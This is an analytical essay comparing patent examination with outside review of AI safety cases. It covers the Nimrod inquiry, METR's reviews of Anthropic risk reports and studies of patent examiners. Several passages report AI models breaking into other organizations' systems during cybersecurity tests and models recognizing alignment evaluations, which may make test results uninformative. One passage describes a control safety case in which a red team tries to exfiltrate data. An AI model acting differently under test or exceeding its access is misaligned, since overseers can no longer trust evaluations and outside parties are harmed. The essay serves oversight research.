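Some of the most important evidence for judging a patent application is unpublished. *Ignoring Information Quality* (2021), a law review article, describes a patent from Theranos, the company that falsely claimed to run medical tests on tiny amounts of blood. During the Covid-19 pandemic, a later owner of the patent used it to sue a company whose diagnostic tests did work. A search of earlier publications can show that somebody else had an idea first, but it can't show that the applicant's technology fails. To establish that, an examiner would need the applicant's test data and some way to check them. Similarly, a reviewer of an AI model needs results that the developer may not have shared.

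## Safety cases written by AI developers

A patent examiner who distrusts an applicant's list of prior art can search public records herself, but a reviewer of an AI safety case usually can't check the evidence independently, because the developer holds the model, the test results and the records of how the model behaved. The developer's choices in writing the case therefore matter more than an inventor's choices in writing an application.

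### How an honest safety case can mislead

The developer first chooses the claim. The chatbot claim described earlier leaves out trained scientists and any use without the safeguards, so a reviewer could check every test and accept the case without knowing what would happen if a thief copied the model and removed the filter.

Developers often also decide what level of risk is too high. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. A company may have good reasons to change a threshold as it learns more, but a reviewer should then compare the results with the old threshold too.

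A developer can mislead a reviewer by choosing which tests to report, even when every reported result is accurate. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the chatbot is unsafe. A safe chatbot passes a certain kind of test 95 percent of the time, and an unsafe one passes 20 percent of the time. If the developer runs one such test and reports a pass, the chance that the chatbot is unsafe falls to about 8 percent. If the developer runs five and reports only one that the chatbot passed, the report looks the same, but the chance falls only to about 22 percent, because an unsafe chatbot will pass at least one of five tests 67 percent of the time. The developer may not mean to deceive anyone, since its staff might sincerely believe that the failed tests were badly designed.

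Developers can also leave out evidence because they have not found it. In July 2026, after searching roughly 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. A misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff found them in August only because they were assembling material for METR, an outside nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

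The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes another late discovery. Anthropic took eleven months to notice a gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous requests. When the company disclosed the gap, it also revised its earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Anyone who reviewed the earlier rating from the company's own evidence would have missed the gap too.

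Finally, a developer can redact passages before it publishes the case. It may want to keep a dangerous method secret or protect its business, but readers can't tell whether a missing passage would have worried or reassured them. The blogger thezvi observed in *Anthropic Risk Report* that outside readers have to presume the company is not silently leaving out the worst.

### The Nimrod safety case

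Older industries have used safety cases for decades. In one of the best-known failures, a mid-air fire destroyed Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force plane, over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 and killed all 14 people on board. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up the Nimrod's safety case, with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to the extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*.

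The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and published the Nimrod Review in 2009. He concluded that leaking fuel had most likely caught fire on a hot-air duct. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints his main findings. BAE Systems had left 40 percent of the hazards "open" and 30 percent "unclassified", and the fire hazard around the duct was among them. He found that the company deliberately did not disclose how much work was unfinished when it handed over the safety case. QinetiQ then approved the work without reading BAE's reports.

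The most important evidence against the safety case was therefore in its author's own files, and an adviser would have found it by asking for the list of open hazards. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes Haddon-Cave as writing that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the accident.

The Nimrod safety case took four years, according to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, so haste alone does not explain its failure. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. He called the exercise "archaeological", according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, because staff dug out old design documents instead of analyzing the aircraft afresh. The ministry accepted the result with little challenge.

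AI developers also argue from past experience. In its August report, Anthropic claims that experience with its earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment (a model secretly pursuing goals its developer did not intend) unlikely in its newer ones. Experience is legitimate evidence, but a good record is weaker evidence about a new model than 30 years of flying was about the Nimrod, because each new model can do things that earlier ones could not. Anthropic also gives three other arguments for the same conclusion.

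One disaster can't show how often safety cases fail. Haddon-Cave examined this safety case because an aircraft had burned, and safety cases that prevent fires don't lead to public inquiries.

### Is the method itself at fault?

Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. An engineer whose job is to argue that an aircraft is safe will look for reasons it is safe. Leveson preferred analysis aimed at finding how the system could cause harm. Hobbs wrote in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (2015) that researchers had shown it to be "extremely difficult, or even impossible" to write a safety case free of this bias.

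Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who defend safety cases, call the risk of confirmation bias a credible objection. They reject other criticisms, such as the belief that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, when it is too late to change the design. They also point out that critics could question the effectiveness and value for money of any safety activity.

Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson, a consultant who reviewed the paper, called this a "bold statement". The higher rates are weak evidence against safety cases, because drilling for oil at sea is dangerous under any rules, and governments may require safety cases where accidents are already likely.

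A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* knew of companies that submitted the same analysis of the same equipment to both civil aviation certifiers and safety-case assessors. The contributor saw no systematic bias among the assessors. This is one person's impression of the people who review safety cases, whereas Leveson's argument is mainly about the people who write them.

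The two sides agree that authors may be biased but disagree about whether another method would do better. An experiment could help settle this. Researchers could plant faults in a system, ask one team to argue that it is safe and another to find ways it could cause harm, and count the faults each team reports.

Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" rather than abolishing them. According to a passage quoted in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), his reason was that their purpose is to manage risk, not to assume safety.

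### Safety cases for AI models

Buhl and colleagues applied the idea to advanced AI in *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024). They proposed that a safety case should state its objective, arguments, evidence and scope, meaning the model and conditions of use it covers. They thought that both companies and regulators could use safety cases, but that much work remained before these could inform important decisions.

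A claim in a safety case such as "this model does not pose an unacceptable risk" sounds more certain than the evidence behind it. In *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases* (2025), Barrett and colleagues tried to assess how much confidence to place in such claims, using the example of an argument that a model could not give much help to cyberattackers. They found confidence hard to quantify, though trying to do so can improve the safety case. They also proposed a way to decide which "defeaters", or reasons the argument might be wrong, the developer should investigate first.

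If a safety case depends on five independent claims, and the developer is 95 percent sure of each, the chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent. A reviewer who finds each claim convincing may therefore still have good reason to doubt the conclusion. To be 95 percent sure of the conclusion, the developer would need to be about 99 percent sure of every claim.

*A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (Korbak et al., 2025) builds Leveson's preferred method into the safety case. It describes a developer that wants to use an AI agent inside the company and must show that the agent could not steal data. A team of staff acts as a hostile agent and tries to get data past the company's defenses. The developer then uses the team's failures as evidence that the agent would fail too, so the strength of the case depends on the quality of the team's attempts.

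### What METR found in Anthropic's reports

Anthropic's risk reports put many of these ideas into practice. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. METR read redacted and unredacted drafts and agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

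METR was more critical of a later report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey of how people used the model. In its May review, METR (2026) objected to the survey's sample size, framing and answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

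In October, METR staff reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report, working only from the company's internal version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its own conclusions.

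The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they attributed this mainly to the models not yet being capable enough to do catastrophic harm, rather than to the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples in the internal version that Anthropic had withheld from the public led the reviewers to think that its monitoring of models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

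METR saw much more for its November reviews of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, its access ran from 12 August to 29 October. METR received test scores for unreleased models and internal measurements of training, and could question researchers, though Anthropic could decline individual requests.

The public version of the August report stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, however, said that a speed-up of more than two was plausible. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public statement was accurate, but "about two" would have been more informative.

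METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much Anthropic's AI R&D had sped up as of October. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what is missing.

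Both withheld items described above made METR more worried, so readers of the public version could come away too reassured. Two examples don't prove that Anthropic redacts selectively, and the company did show the material to a critic.

METR also kept accepting Anthropic's conclusions for reasons that Anthropic's evidence did not establish. This matters for the next report because, if a model is safe mainly for lack of the capability to do great harm, that reason disappears as models improve. The developer will then need stronger evidence about safeguards than the evidence METR found inadequate.

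### Models that only the developer holds

If a patent examiner misses prior art, such as an old lure catalogue, a competitor can find another copy years later and challenge the patent. Outsiders have no similar chance to catch what an evaluator missed in an unreleased AI model, and they may not even know the model exists. When Anthropic assessed its risks in July 2026, its most capable model overall was one it used only internally.

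METR's recent assessment of Anthropic's research did not fully solve this problem. METR relied on records and interviews, and neither requested nor received access to run the unreleased models itself. If staff had set up a test badly and the recorded score was too low as a result, METR might have spotted the mistake from the test's description, but could not have rerun it.

The problem is smaller once a developer releases a model, because outsiders can then test it, and smaller still if they can download it. But by then the public is already exposed to any risks the testers find.

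### Models that recognize tests

A fishing lure works the same way whether or not an examiner is watching, but an AI model that can tell a test from ordinary use may behave well in the test and differently afterward. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

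Test results can be almost uninformative when a model suspects it is being tested. Suppose testers run 500 trials and see no dangerous behavior, but find signs in 480 of them that the model suspected a test. If they trust all 500 trials, they can be 95 percent confident that the true rate of dangerous behavior is below 0.6 percent, but if they trust only the other 20, that upper bound rises to about 14 percent. Even those 20 may be unreliable, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

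However, a model that suspects a test does not necessarily change its behavior. The 96 percent figure measures only how often the model considered that it might be being tested. Testers need to measure the effect on behavior separately, for example by making the tests more realistic and checking whether the model's behavior gets worse.

Evaluators had already had this difficulty with earlier Claude models. Ivanov quotes Anthropic's account of tests of Opus 4.6 by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. Apollo received one version of the model on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. It found no severe misalignment, but the model mentioned so often that it might be in a test that Apollo did not think it could learn much without substantial further experiments. In March, METR (2026) also warned that test recognition might have weakened Anthropic's own assessment of the model.

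Apollo's response was better than reporting a pass. A government body could do the same and report "no conclusion" as a separate result, so that a developer could not cite an uninformative test as evidence of safety.

Developers can also monitor models at work instead of relying only on tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes using fixed tests, simulating deployment, and monitoring models during training and in real use. Ordinary work gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested. But the developer owns the records of that work, so outside reviewers need its permission to read them.

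### Testing institutes and embedded assessors

Two kinds of outside review now address these problems. Government institutes test the models themselves, and embedded assessors work inside a company with nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic gave a team of six from METR this kind of access in October 2026 (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

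| Reviewer | What the reviewer can examine | What the developer controls |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | The model itself, using the institute's own tests | Whether to give access |
| METR's October review of Anthropic | The internal version of the risk report | Could redact or veto the review |
| METR staff embedded at Anthropic | Internal information, with employee-like access | Can require narrow redactions; no veto |
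| Anthropic's other evaluators | Less than METR | More limits on what they can publish |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Whatever falls within an agreed scope | Can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Cotropia and colleagues found that patent examiners rely almost entirely on prior art they find themselves. If AI reviewers also learn most from their own searching, the best arrangement gives them the most freedom to search. This inference from patent examination is imperfect, because examiners may ignore applicants' documents partly for lack of time.

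By this standard, METR's October review was the weakest arrangement in the table. The reviewers read only what Anthropic had written, like an examiner who reads only the applicant's list. Their careful reading was still worthwhile because it found serious faults in the argument, but they could not look for incidents the report left out.

The British institute's testing is the closest to a patent examiner's own search, because its staff choose the tests and see the results directly, without depending on the developer's survey or choice of claim. But they are also the reviewers most exposed to the risk that a model recognizes it is being tested, and they cannot learn what happened inside the company by running a model.

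Embedded assessors can look for that. They have access that patent examiners lack, since an examiner cannot go into an inventor's workshop and read her notebooks. Such access would also have helped with the Nimrod, because the list of open hazards was in BAE's files. The institutes and the embedded assessors therefore make up for each other's weaknesses, and a government would lose something by treating one as a substitute for the other.

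The terms of an assessment also matter. OpenAI's assessors work within an agreed scope, so they may not examine a problem outside it. If publication is delayed, a warning could also appear after the model's release. Anthropic has likened METR's team to the examiners that regulators station in large banks, but bank examiners have legal authority, while METR's team has only the company's agreement. Anthropic wants its evaluators to be financially and operationally independent, but an embedded team still depends on the company for access, so it has the same reason to soften its reports as any other voluntary tester.

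Another way to reduce the developer's influence is for the reviewer to write the assessment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* did this for Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that the companies used internally. METR chose the questions, and the companies could not choose the claim being assessed, though they still held most of the evidence. METR stated that, apart from the redactions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

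Even with full access, assessors can't read everything. Suppose each of Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents appeared in only one of its 481 million transcripts. An assessor who read 100,000 transcripts at random would have less than a one-in-1,000 chance of finding any of them. She would have to rely on automated searches, as Anthropic did when it used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by its first scan. To check such a search, she could write realistic incidents, hide them among the transcripts without telling the company's staff, and see how many the search finds.

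## Reviewers' expertise and disagreement between reviewers

Two conscientious reviewers can read the same evidence and reach different decisions. One patent examiner may think that putting a turbine inside a lighted fishing lure is obvious, while a colleague thinks it deserves a patent. If such disagreements are common, the outcome of an application depends partly on which examiner receives it, and a government could improve its reviews by changing whom it hires and how it trains them.

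### How much depends on the examiner

In *Are All Patent Examiners Equal?*, Cockburn, Kortum and Stern (2003) began with 182 patents whose validity a US appeals court had decided between 1997 and 2000. They identified the 196 examiners who had worked on these patents and collected nearly 300,000 patents those examiners had handled since 1976.

They then estimated that the examiner accounted for about 12 percent of the variation in how often later patents cited a patent, 8 percent of the variation in how long approval took, and 3 percent of the variation in the number of claims. Part of this is because examiners work in different fields, but the differences between examiners remained statistically significant after they controlled for technology and year. Frakes and Wasserman later summarized the study as showing that an applicant's outcome is "largely" a function of the examiner. That is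 too strong, since most of the variation was not attributable to the examiner.

Who the examiner is matters more for the things she decides herself. Lemley and Sampat (2012), in *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes*, studied 9,960 applications from January 2001 and counted the earlier patents that the examiner, rather than the applicant, had cited. The art unit alone explained 18 percent of the variation in that count, and the art unit and the examiner's identity together explained 53 percent. In a 2004 study that Frakes and Wasserman describe, Doug Lichtman attributed about two-thirds of the variation in how strictly examiners edited claims to differences between examiners. Feng and Jaravel, in *Crafting IP*, suggest that examiners affect the value of patents mainly through such edits.

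The appeals court found just over half of the 182 patents invalid. Cockburn and colleagues could not detect any effect of the examiner's experience on these rulings. But the examiners in their sample had worked at the office for nearly 19 years on average, so the study provides little evidence about beginners.

The average number of citations an examiner's patents received from later patents was a better predictor of whether the court upheld a patent she had granted. If her patents received about 10 citations each instead of the average 6, the court was 14 percentage points less likely to uphold her patent. She may have been generous, granting broad claims that later inventors could not avoid citing, or she may have worked in a fast-moving field. The relationship grew stronger when the researchers controlled for the patents' specific technology, which suggests generosity. This evidence is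 suggestive at best, because the sample had only 182 patents and they were unusually contested.

### Inconsistent decisions and low standards

Examiners at a patent office could agree on every application and still grant too many patents, if they were all equally lenient. In *Low-quality patents in the eye of the beholder*, de Rassenfosse, Griffiths and colleagues (2021) tried to separate the two problems using 408,133 inventions whose owners had applied to at least two of the five largest patent offices between 2000 and 2006.

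In their model, each invention has a hidden merit, c, and each office has a standard, s. Each decision includes a random error, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. An office grants the patent if merit plus error exceeds its standard, so the chance of a grant is Φ(c − s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The researchers set China's standard at zero, estimated the other offices' standards relative to it, and adjusted for features such as the number of claims and whether the applicant was local.

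The last two columns below apply the formula to a weak invention and to one of roughly average merit.

| Office | Estimated standard (s) | Chance of a grant if c = 1.5 | Chance of a grant if c = 3.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0 | 93% | Over 99% |
| United States | 0.90 | 73% | Over 99% |
| South Korea | 1.21 | 61% | Over 99% |
| Europe | 1.84 | 37% | 98% |
| Japan | 2.40 | 18% | 92% |

The offices mostly agree about good inventions, but whether a weak one gets a patent depends heavily on which office examines it and on chance in the individual decision.

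The offices disagreed about 31 percent of the inventions. Differences in standards could explain about two-thirds of these disagreements, while in the rest at least one office had departed from its own standard. The researchers also worked out why some granted patents had failed elsewhere:

| | US patents | Japanese patents |
|---|---|---|
| Refused by at least one other office | 25.2% | 13.9% |
| Because the granting office had a lower standard | 19.2% | 1.7% |
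| Because the granting office broke its own standard | 1.2% | 9.5% |
| Because another office refused by mistake | 4.8% | 2.7% |

Japan's share of mistaken grants is larger because its standard is stricter. More inventions fall short of a high standard, so more can be granted by mistake. The US office made the opposite mistake more often. By its own standard, it wrongly refused 5.1 percent of the applications in the sample and wrongly granted 1.1 percent.

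The share of US patents that are invalid could be higher than about 1 percent, because the model defines an office's standard as whatever its examiners apply on average. If short hours make all of them more lenient, the model counts this as a lower standard rather than as extra mistakes. It also can't detect a flaw that every office missed. More than half of the inventions went to only two offices, which leaves little evidence about which office was wrong when they disagreed.

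The study is therefore much better evidence about consistency than about validity. It suggests that a government worried about weak US patents should look at what pushes all examiners toward approval, such as their hours, before it looks at the differences between them. But consistency may be harder to achieve in new fields. In a 2016 version of the research, de Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Webster found that grants inconsistent with an office's own standard were generally more common in software and biotechnology than in mechanical engineering.

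### Why experience looked like laxity

Lemley and Sampat's results seemed to show that more experienced patent examiners are worse reviewers, contrary to what a government choosing reviewers might assume. The figures below compare examiners within the same art units.

| Examiner's experience | Applications granted | Patents granted without any rejection | Earlier patents the examiner cited |
|---|---|---|---|
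| 0–1 years | 66% | 11% | 6.6 |
| 2–4 years | 72% | 17% | 6.2 |
| 5–7 years | 77% | 22% | 5.6 |
| 8 years or more | 78% | 24% | 4.8 |

Experienced examiners might have granted more patents because they were better at recognizing good inventions, so the researchers compared the US decisions with the European office's decisions on the same inventions. When the European office had approved an invention, the US examiner's experience made no significant difference to the grant rate. When it had refused one, the newest examiners granted 54 percent of the US applications and the most experienced granted 65 percent. The experienced examiners' additional grants therefore went mostly to inventions that the European office had refused.

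Examiners who left by the end of 2006 had granted patents at almost exactly the same rate as equally experienced colleagues who stayed, which is evidence against the explanation that the strictest examiners leave early for better jobs. Lemley and Sampat had applications from only one month, so they could not see whether any examiner had changed over time and could not choose between the remaining explanations.

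Comparing examiners at a single point in time can confuse the effect of experience with the effect of when they joined. Suppose an examiner who joined in 1991 has always granted 78 percent of her applications, and one who joined in 2000 has always granted 66 percent. In 2001, the more experienced examiner's grant rate would be 12 percentage points higher, which could be mistaken for an effect of experience even though neither examiner's rate has changed.

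Frakes and Wasserman avoided this problem by following individual examiners for years. Part of the apparent effect of experience came from promotions, which cut the hours per application. Another part came from the year of hiring, because examiners who joined in the 1990s granted substantially more applications throughout their careers than those who joined in the 2000s. After accounting for both, they found that grant rates rose during an examiner's early years and then fell strongly, so long experience by itself seems to make examiners stricter.

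But this last result is uncertain. An examiner's hiring year plus her years of experience always equals the current year, so no amount of data can fully separate the effects of the three without a further assumption.

### Habits from the first years

Frakes and Wasserman, who analyzed more than 1.5 million applications for their 2016 study, point to the office's culture and training at the time of hiring to explain why an examiner's hiring year matters for so long. The office's leaders encouraged examiners to grant patents more readily in the 1990s than in the mid-2000s. New examiners also learned mainly from a few senior colleagues, especially before 2006.

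The timing of the changes fits this explanation, but the office may also have attracted different kinds of people in different years, for example when private companies were hiring heavily.

Instructions from leadership affect people differently. During the 1990s, a federal reform program urged examiners to treat applicants as customers. Some examiners told Cockburn and colleagues that this had changed how they dealt with applicants' attorneys, while others said it "made no difference" to their daily work.

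Colleagues also influence examiners' decisions. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Knowledge Spillovers and Learning in the Workplace*, combined patent applications from 2001 to 2012 with personnel records. When the grant rate of an examiner's peers was one standard deviation higher, her own rate in her first two years was 0.15 standard deviations higher. If both standard deviations were 20 percentage points, her rate would be 3 points higher.

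Such effects are hard to measure because neighbors in an art unit receive similar applications and influence each other in both directions, so the researchers used several methods to address these problems. As the paper's title indicates, they interpret the effect partly as learning, which can spread good search techniques as easily as bad habits.

### Specialists and misrouted applications

Righi and Simcoe (2019), in *Patent examiner specialization*, found that examiners specialize even within narrow subdivisions of a technology, though less so in computers and software. More specialized examiners granted a smaller share of the applications they examined.

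A specialist may refuse more applications because she knows where to look for an earlier document that defeats a claim, or because her specialty attracts weaker applications. The same study found that applications do not reach examiners at random, so it can't establish that specialization caused the difference.

This result adds to the earlier doubts about random assignment. In interviews with Lemley and Sampat, most supervisors said they sorted applications by subject and then assigned them by the last digit of the serial number. Lemley and Sampat found no consistent relationship between an examiner's experience and the length of the applications she received or the number of countries where the applicants had filed. Both studies can be right if examiners receive different kinds of applications but experienced examiners don't receive better ones. Studies that follow one examiner through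 a promotion depend less on random assignment, since her specialty seldom changes when she is promoted.

Examiners often work outside their specialty. In a 2016 GAO survey, 75 percent said they had encountered misclassified applications. Only an estimated 42 percent said they always or often received applications whose prior art they knew from their education or earlier jobs.

In October 2020 the patent office introduced an algorithm that matches each application's classification codes to the applications an examiner has handled before. The Commerce Department's inspector general found in 2023 that the office had not designed or introduced the system effectively. In a survey that year, examiners told the office that the system was "broken". Officials say they are working on the problem and exploring a replacement.

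An examiner who receives the wrong application has to arrange the transfer herself, which takes so long that many keep it. Keeping it may make later routing worse, because the routing algorithm learns from what she has examined. If the application becomes a patent, it stays under the wrong heading, where future examiners may not find it.

Examiners in most of GAO's focus groups said they had to teach themselves about unfamiliar technologies. One examiner, who mainly reviews applications for cancer tests, also receives applications that use AI in biology and needs time to learn about the AI. Another said that when supervisors grant extra time, they typically give one or two hours.

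The earlier search calculation shows why that is too little. Suppose a specialist searches for 20 hours with k = 0.1 and misses 13.5 percent of flaws. A nonspecialist with the same 20 hours spends four of them learning the subject and then finds flaws half as fast (k = 0.05).

| Examiner | Hours of searching | Flaws missed |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 20 | 13.5% |
| Nonspecialist | 16 | 45% |
| Nonspecialist with two extra hours | 18 | 41% |
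| Nonspecialist with 24 extra hours | 40 | 13.5% |

With these made-up numbers, sending the application to the right person is worth as much as giving the wrong person 24 more hours. An office that has the right specialist should therefore make it easy to transfer applications before it pays for more time.

Some applications combine several technologies, so no single examiner is the right person to review them. Frakes and Wasserman describe a study in which Saurabh Vishnubhakat and Arti Rai compared about 60 applications in an art unit that covers both biology and information science with about 60 similar ones in an ordinary software unit. The mixed unit issued significantly more rejections. Its examiners' training and education may be the reason, but Vishnubhakat and Rai acknowledged that their method could not show this.

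### Whom AI evaluation bodies hire

An AI safety case usually combines several fields, as these applications do. The chatbot case described earlier needs at least four kinds of reviewer:

- A biologist, to judge whether the chatbot's answers would help someone make a weapon.
- A security specialist, who tries to defeat the refusals and the filter.
- A machine-learning engineer, to check that the tests brought out the model's full ability.
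- Someone trained in safety arguments, to look for gaps between the evidence and the conclusion.

The UK AI Security Institute has recruited for all four kinds of work. Its research covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, safeguards and models' ability to act on their own, and it has had staff working on safety cases since 2024. The American center said in 2025 that it would concentrate on risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The EU AI Office began advertising for technology specialists in 2024. None of this shows how many people each body has in each field, which matters more than whether the body lists the field.

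Pay is an obvious difficulty. In 2025 the UK's AISI advertised technical research jobs at roughly £65,000 to £145,000 (about $190,000) a year, depending on seniority. A special allowance on top of the normal civil service salary made up much of the higher packages. In the same year Anthropic advertised many US research engineering jobs at more than $300,000 before any shares. Salaries are generally higher in the United States, so this comparison exaggerates the gap for someone who wants to stay in London. Both employers may also pay more now.

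Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with bringing top technical people into government despite paying less than private companies. They call its technical staff "its most critical asset" and warn against overstretching them. Their article is an opinion piece, and they do not say whether some specialties are harder to fill than others. Biologists may be easier to attract than machine-learning engineers because AI developers compete for fewer of them, but this is a guess.

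People who give up half their pay to look for dangers in AI may also worry about those dangers more than most engineers do. In de Rassenfosse and colleagues' terms, this would make the institute's standard stricter without making its decisions less consistent, so ministers should not treat agreement among its staff as proof that the standard is right.

There is little public evidence on how long AI testers stay. Changes of director at the American center are weak evidence of turnover among its testers. Lemley and Sampat report that 27 percent of the examiners the patent office hired in 2001 had left by the end of 2006. Even moderate turnover would affect a small team. If each of two biologists independently has a 20 percent chance of leaving within a year, the team has a 36 percent chance of losing at least one.

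### One or two reviewers per specialism

Many different examiners review the applications of a company that files 100 patents, so the effects of lenient and strict examiners partly cancel out. But an AI developer may get the same two biologists every time it submits a model. If they underestimate how much a chatbot helps an attacker, they will probably do so for every model.

One advantage is that results from the same reviewers are easier to compare. If the biologists underestimate every model's danger by the same amount, they will still notice that the newest one is more dangerous than the last, but they may wrongly judge it safe enough to release.

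Hiring more reviewers improves accuracy less if they all learned the job in the same place. Suppose reviewers estimate how often a chatbot gives dangerous help, and a single reviewer's estimate has a typical error (standard deviation) of 10 percentage points. The table shows the typical error when several reviewers average their estimates. The last column assumes that half of the variance in each reviewer's error comes from habits that all the reviewers share.

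| Number of reviewers | Independent reviewers | Reviewers with shared habits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 points | 10 points |
| 2 | 7.1 points | 8.7 points |
| 10 | 3.2 points | 7.4 points |

Two independent reviewers do slightly better than ten who share habits. An institute with two posts in biology could therefore gain more by hiring from different laboratories than by having the first biologist train the second. It could also ask another country's institute to judge the same test results.

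Early habits may be unusually strong at AI evaluation bodies, though this is an inference from the patent studies. A new patent examiner joins a whole art unit, while a new biologist at an AI institute may have only one colleague to learn from. AISI is three years old, so its earliest testers formed their habits on much weaker models. It may soon use its extra funding to hire many people at once, and they will learn from the existing staff. A written guide to what counts as dangerous help, with worked examples, would make the existing habits visible and let newcomers question them.

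A lone specialist is also hard to supervise. Cockburn and colleagues pointed out that when one patent examiner handles nearly everything in a narrow field, an auditor can't easily tell whether her decisions reflect the technology or her own preferences. They added that the standards for a new technology depend heavily on the few people who examine it first. An institute with only one biologist has the same difficulty supervising her. If she rates every model as low risk, the models may be harmless or she may be lenient, and nobody else there may know enough biology to tell which.

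Automated tests make results depend less on the individual evaluator, because a computer scores an answer the same way whoever starts the test. People still choose the tests and the tools the model can use, and decide when to stop looking and what the scores mean. These decisions are more like a patent examiner's search and editing of claims, the tasks on which examiners differed most.

In a small team, specialists will not always be free when a developer offers access. If each biologist is on leave or busy with another model one-fifth of the time, a body with one biologist will have none available for one model in five. With two biologists whose absences are unrelated, that falls to one in 25. When no biologist is free, it is tempting to give the work to an available chemist or security specialist, much as a patent examiner keeps a misrouted application.

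The substitute may report a pass when a biologist would have found a problem. To prevent this, an institute could state which kinds of specialist took part in each review and list any part of the safety case that no suitable specialist checked. It could also pay outside biologists to be on call and get their security clearance in advance, since a three-week access period leaves no time to recruit one.

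## Reviewers who later work for the companies they review

Some specialists who leave an AI institute will work for developers whose models they tested. Many patent examiners make a similar move, usually to the law firms that file applications for inventors. These firms pay much better than the patent office and mention their former examiners in their advertising. An examiner who hopes to join one has a reason not to annoy it while deciding its applications.

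### Linking decisions to later jobs

In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) tested whether patent examiners favor the firms that later hire them. Anyone who represents inventors before the US patent office must join a public register that lists their employer. The researchers matched four archived copies of the register, from 2009 to 2015, with the office's records of who examined each application. This let them link about a million applications to the law firm that filed them, the examiner's decision, and the examiner's next job. Examiners who later joined the register had handled 7 percent of these applications.

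Examiners know which law firm they are dealing with. The cover sheet of an office action shows the examiner's name and the law firm's name and address, but has no space for the inventor's employer.

Examiners granted 63 percent of all the applications. The table shows how examiners who later left for a law firm treated that firm and nearby firms, compared with other firms. The ranges come from different versions of the estimates.

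| Law firm that filed the application | Rise in grant rate (percentage points) | Citations that the granted patents later received |
|---|---|---|
| The examiner's future employer | 8.5 to 11.9 | 21–27% fewer |
| Another firm in the same ZIP code | 4.2 to 7.5 | 6–8% fewer |
| Another firm elsewhere in the same city | 1.0 to 3.4 | 6–11% fewer |

Examiners also seem to have granted broader patents to their future employers. Examination adds about 65 words to the shortest independent claim on average, and the extra words usually narrow it. Examiners added about 12 to 14 fewer words when the applicant's law firm later hired them. This evidence is less reliable, because the claim texts contained errors and some estimates shrank when Tabakovic and Wollmann limited the influence of extreme values.

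### Favors or familiarity?

Suppose an examiner grants 60 percent of the applications from most law firms but 70 percent of those from one firm, which later hires her. Her colleagues grant 60 percent of that firm's applications. She is not lenient in general, and the firm's applications are not better in general, so the extra 10 percentage points must come from something specific to her and that firm. The main estimates come from this kind of comparison across thousands of examiners and firms.

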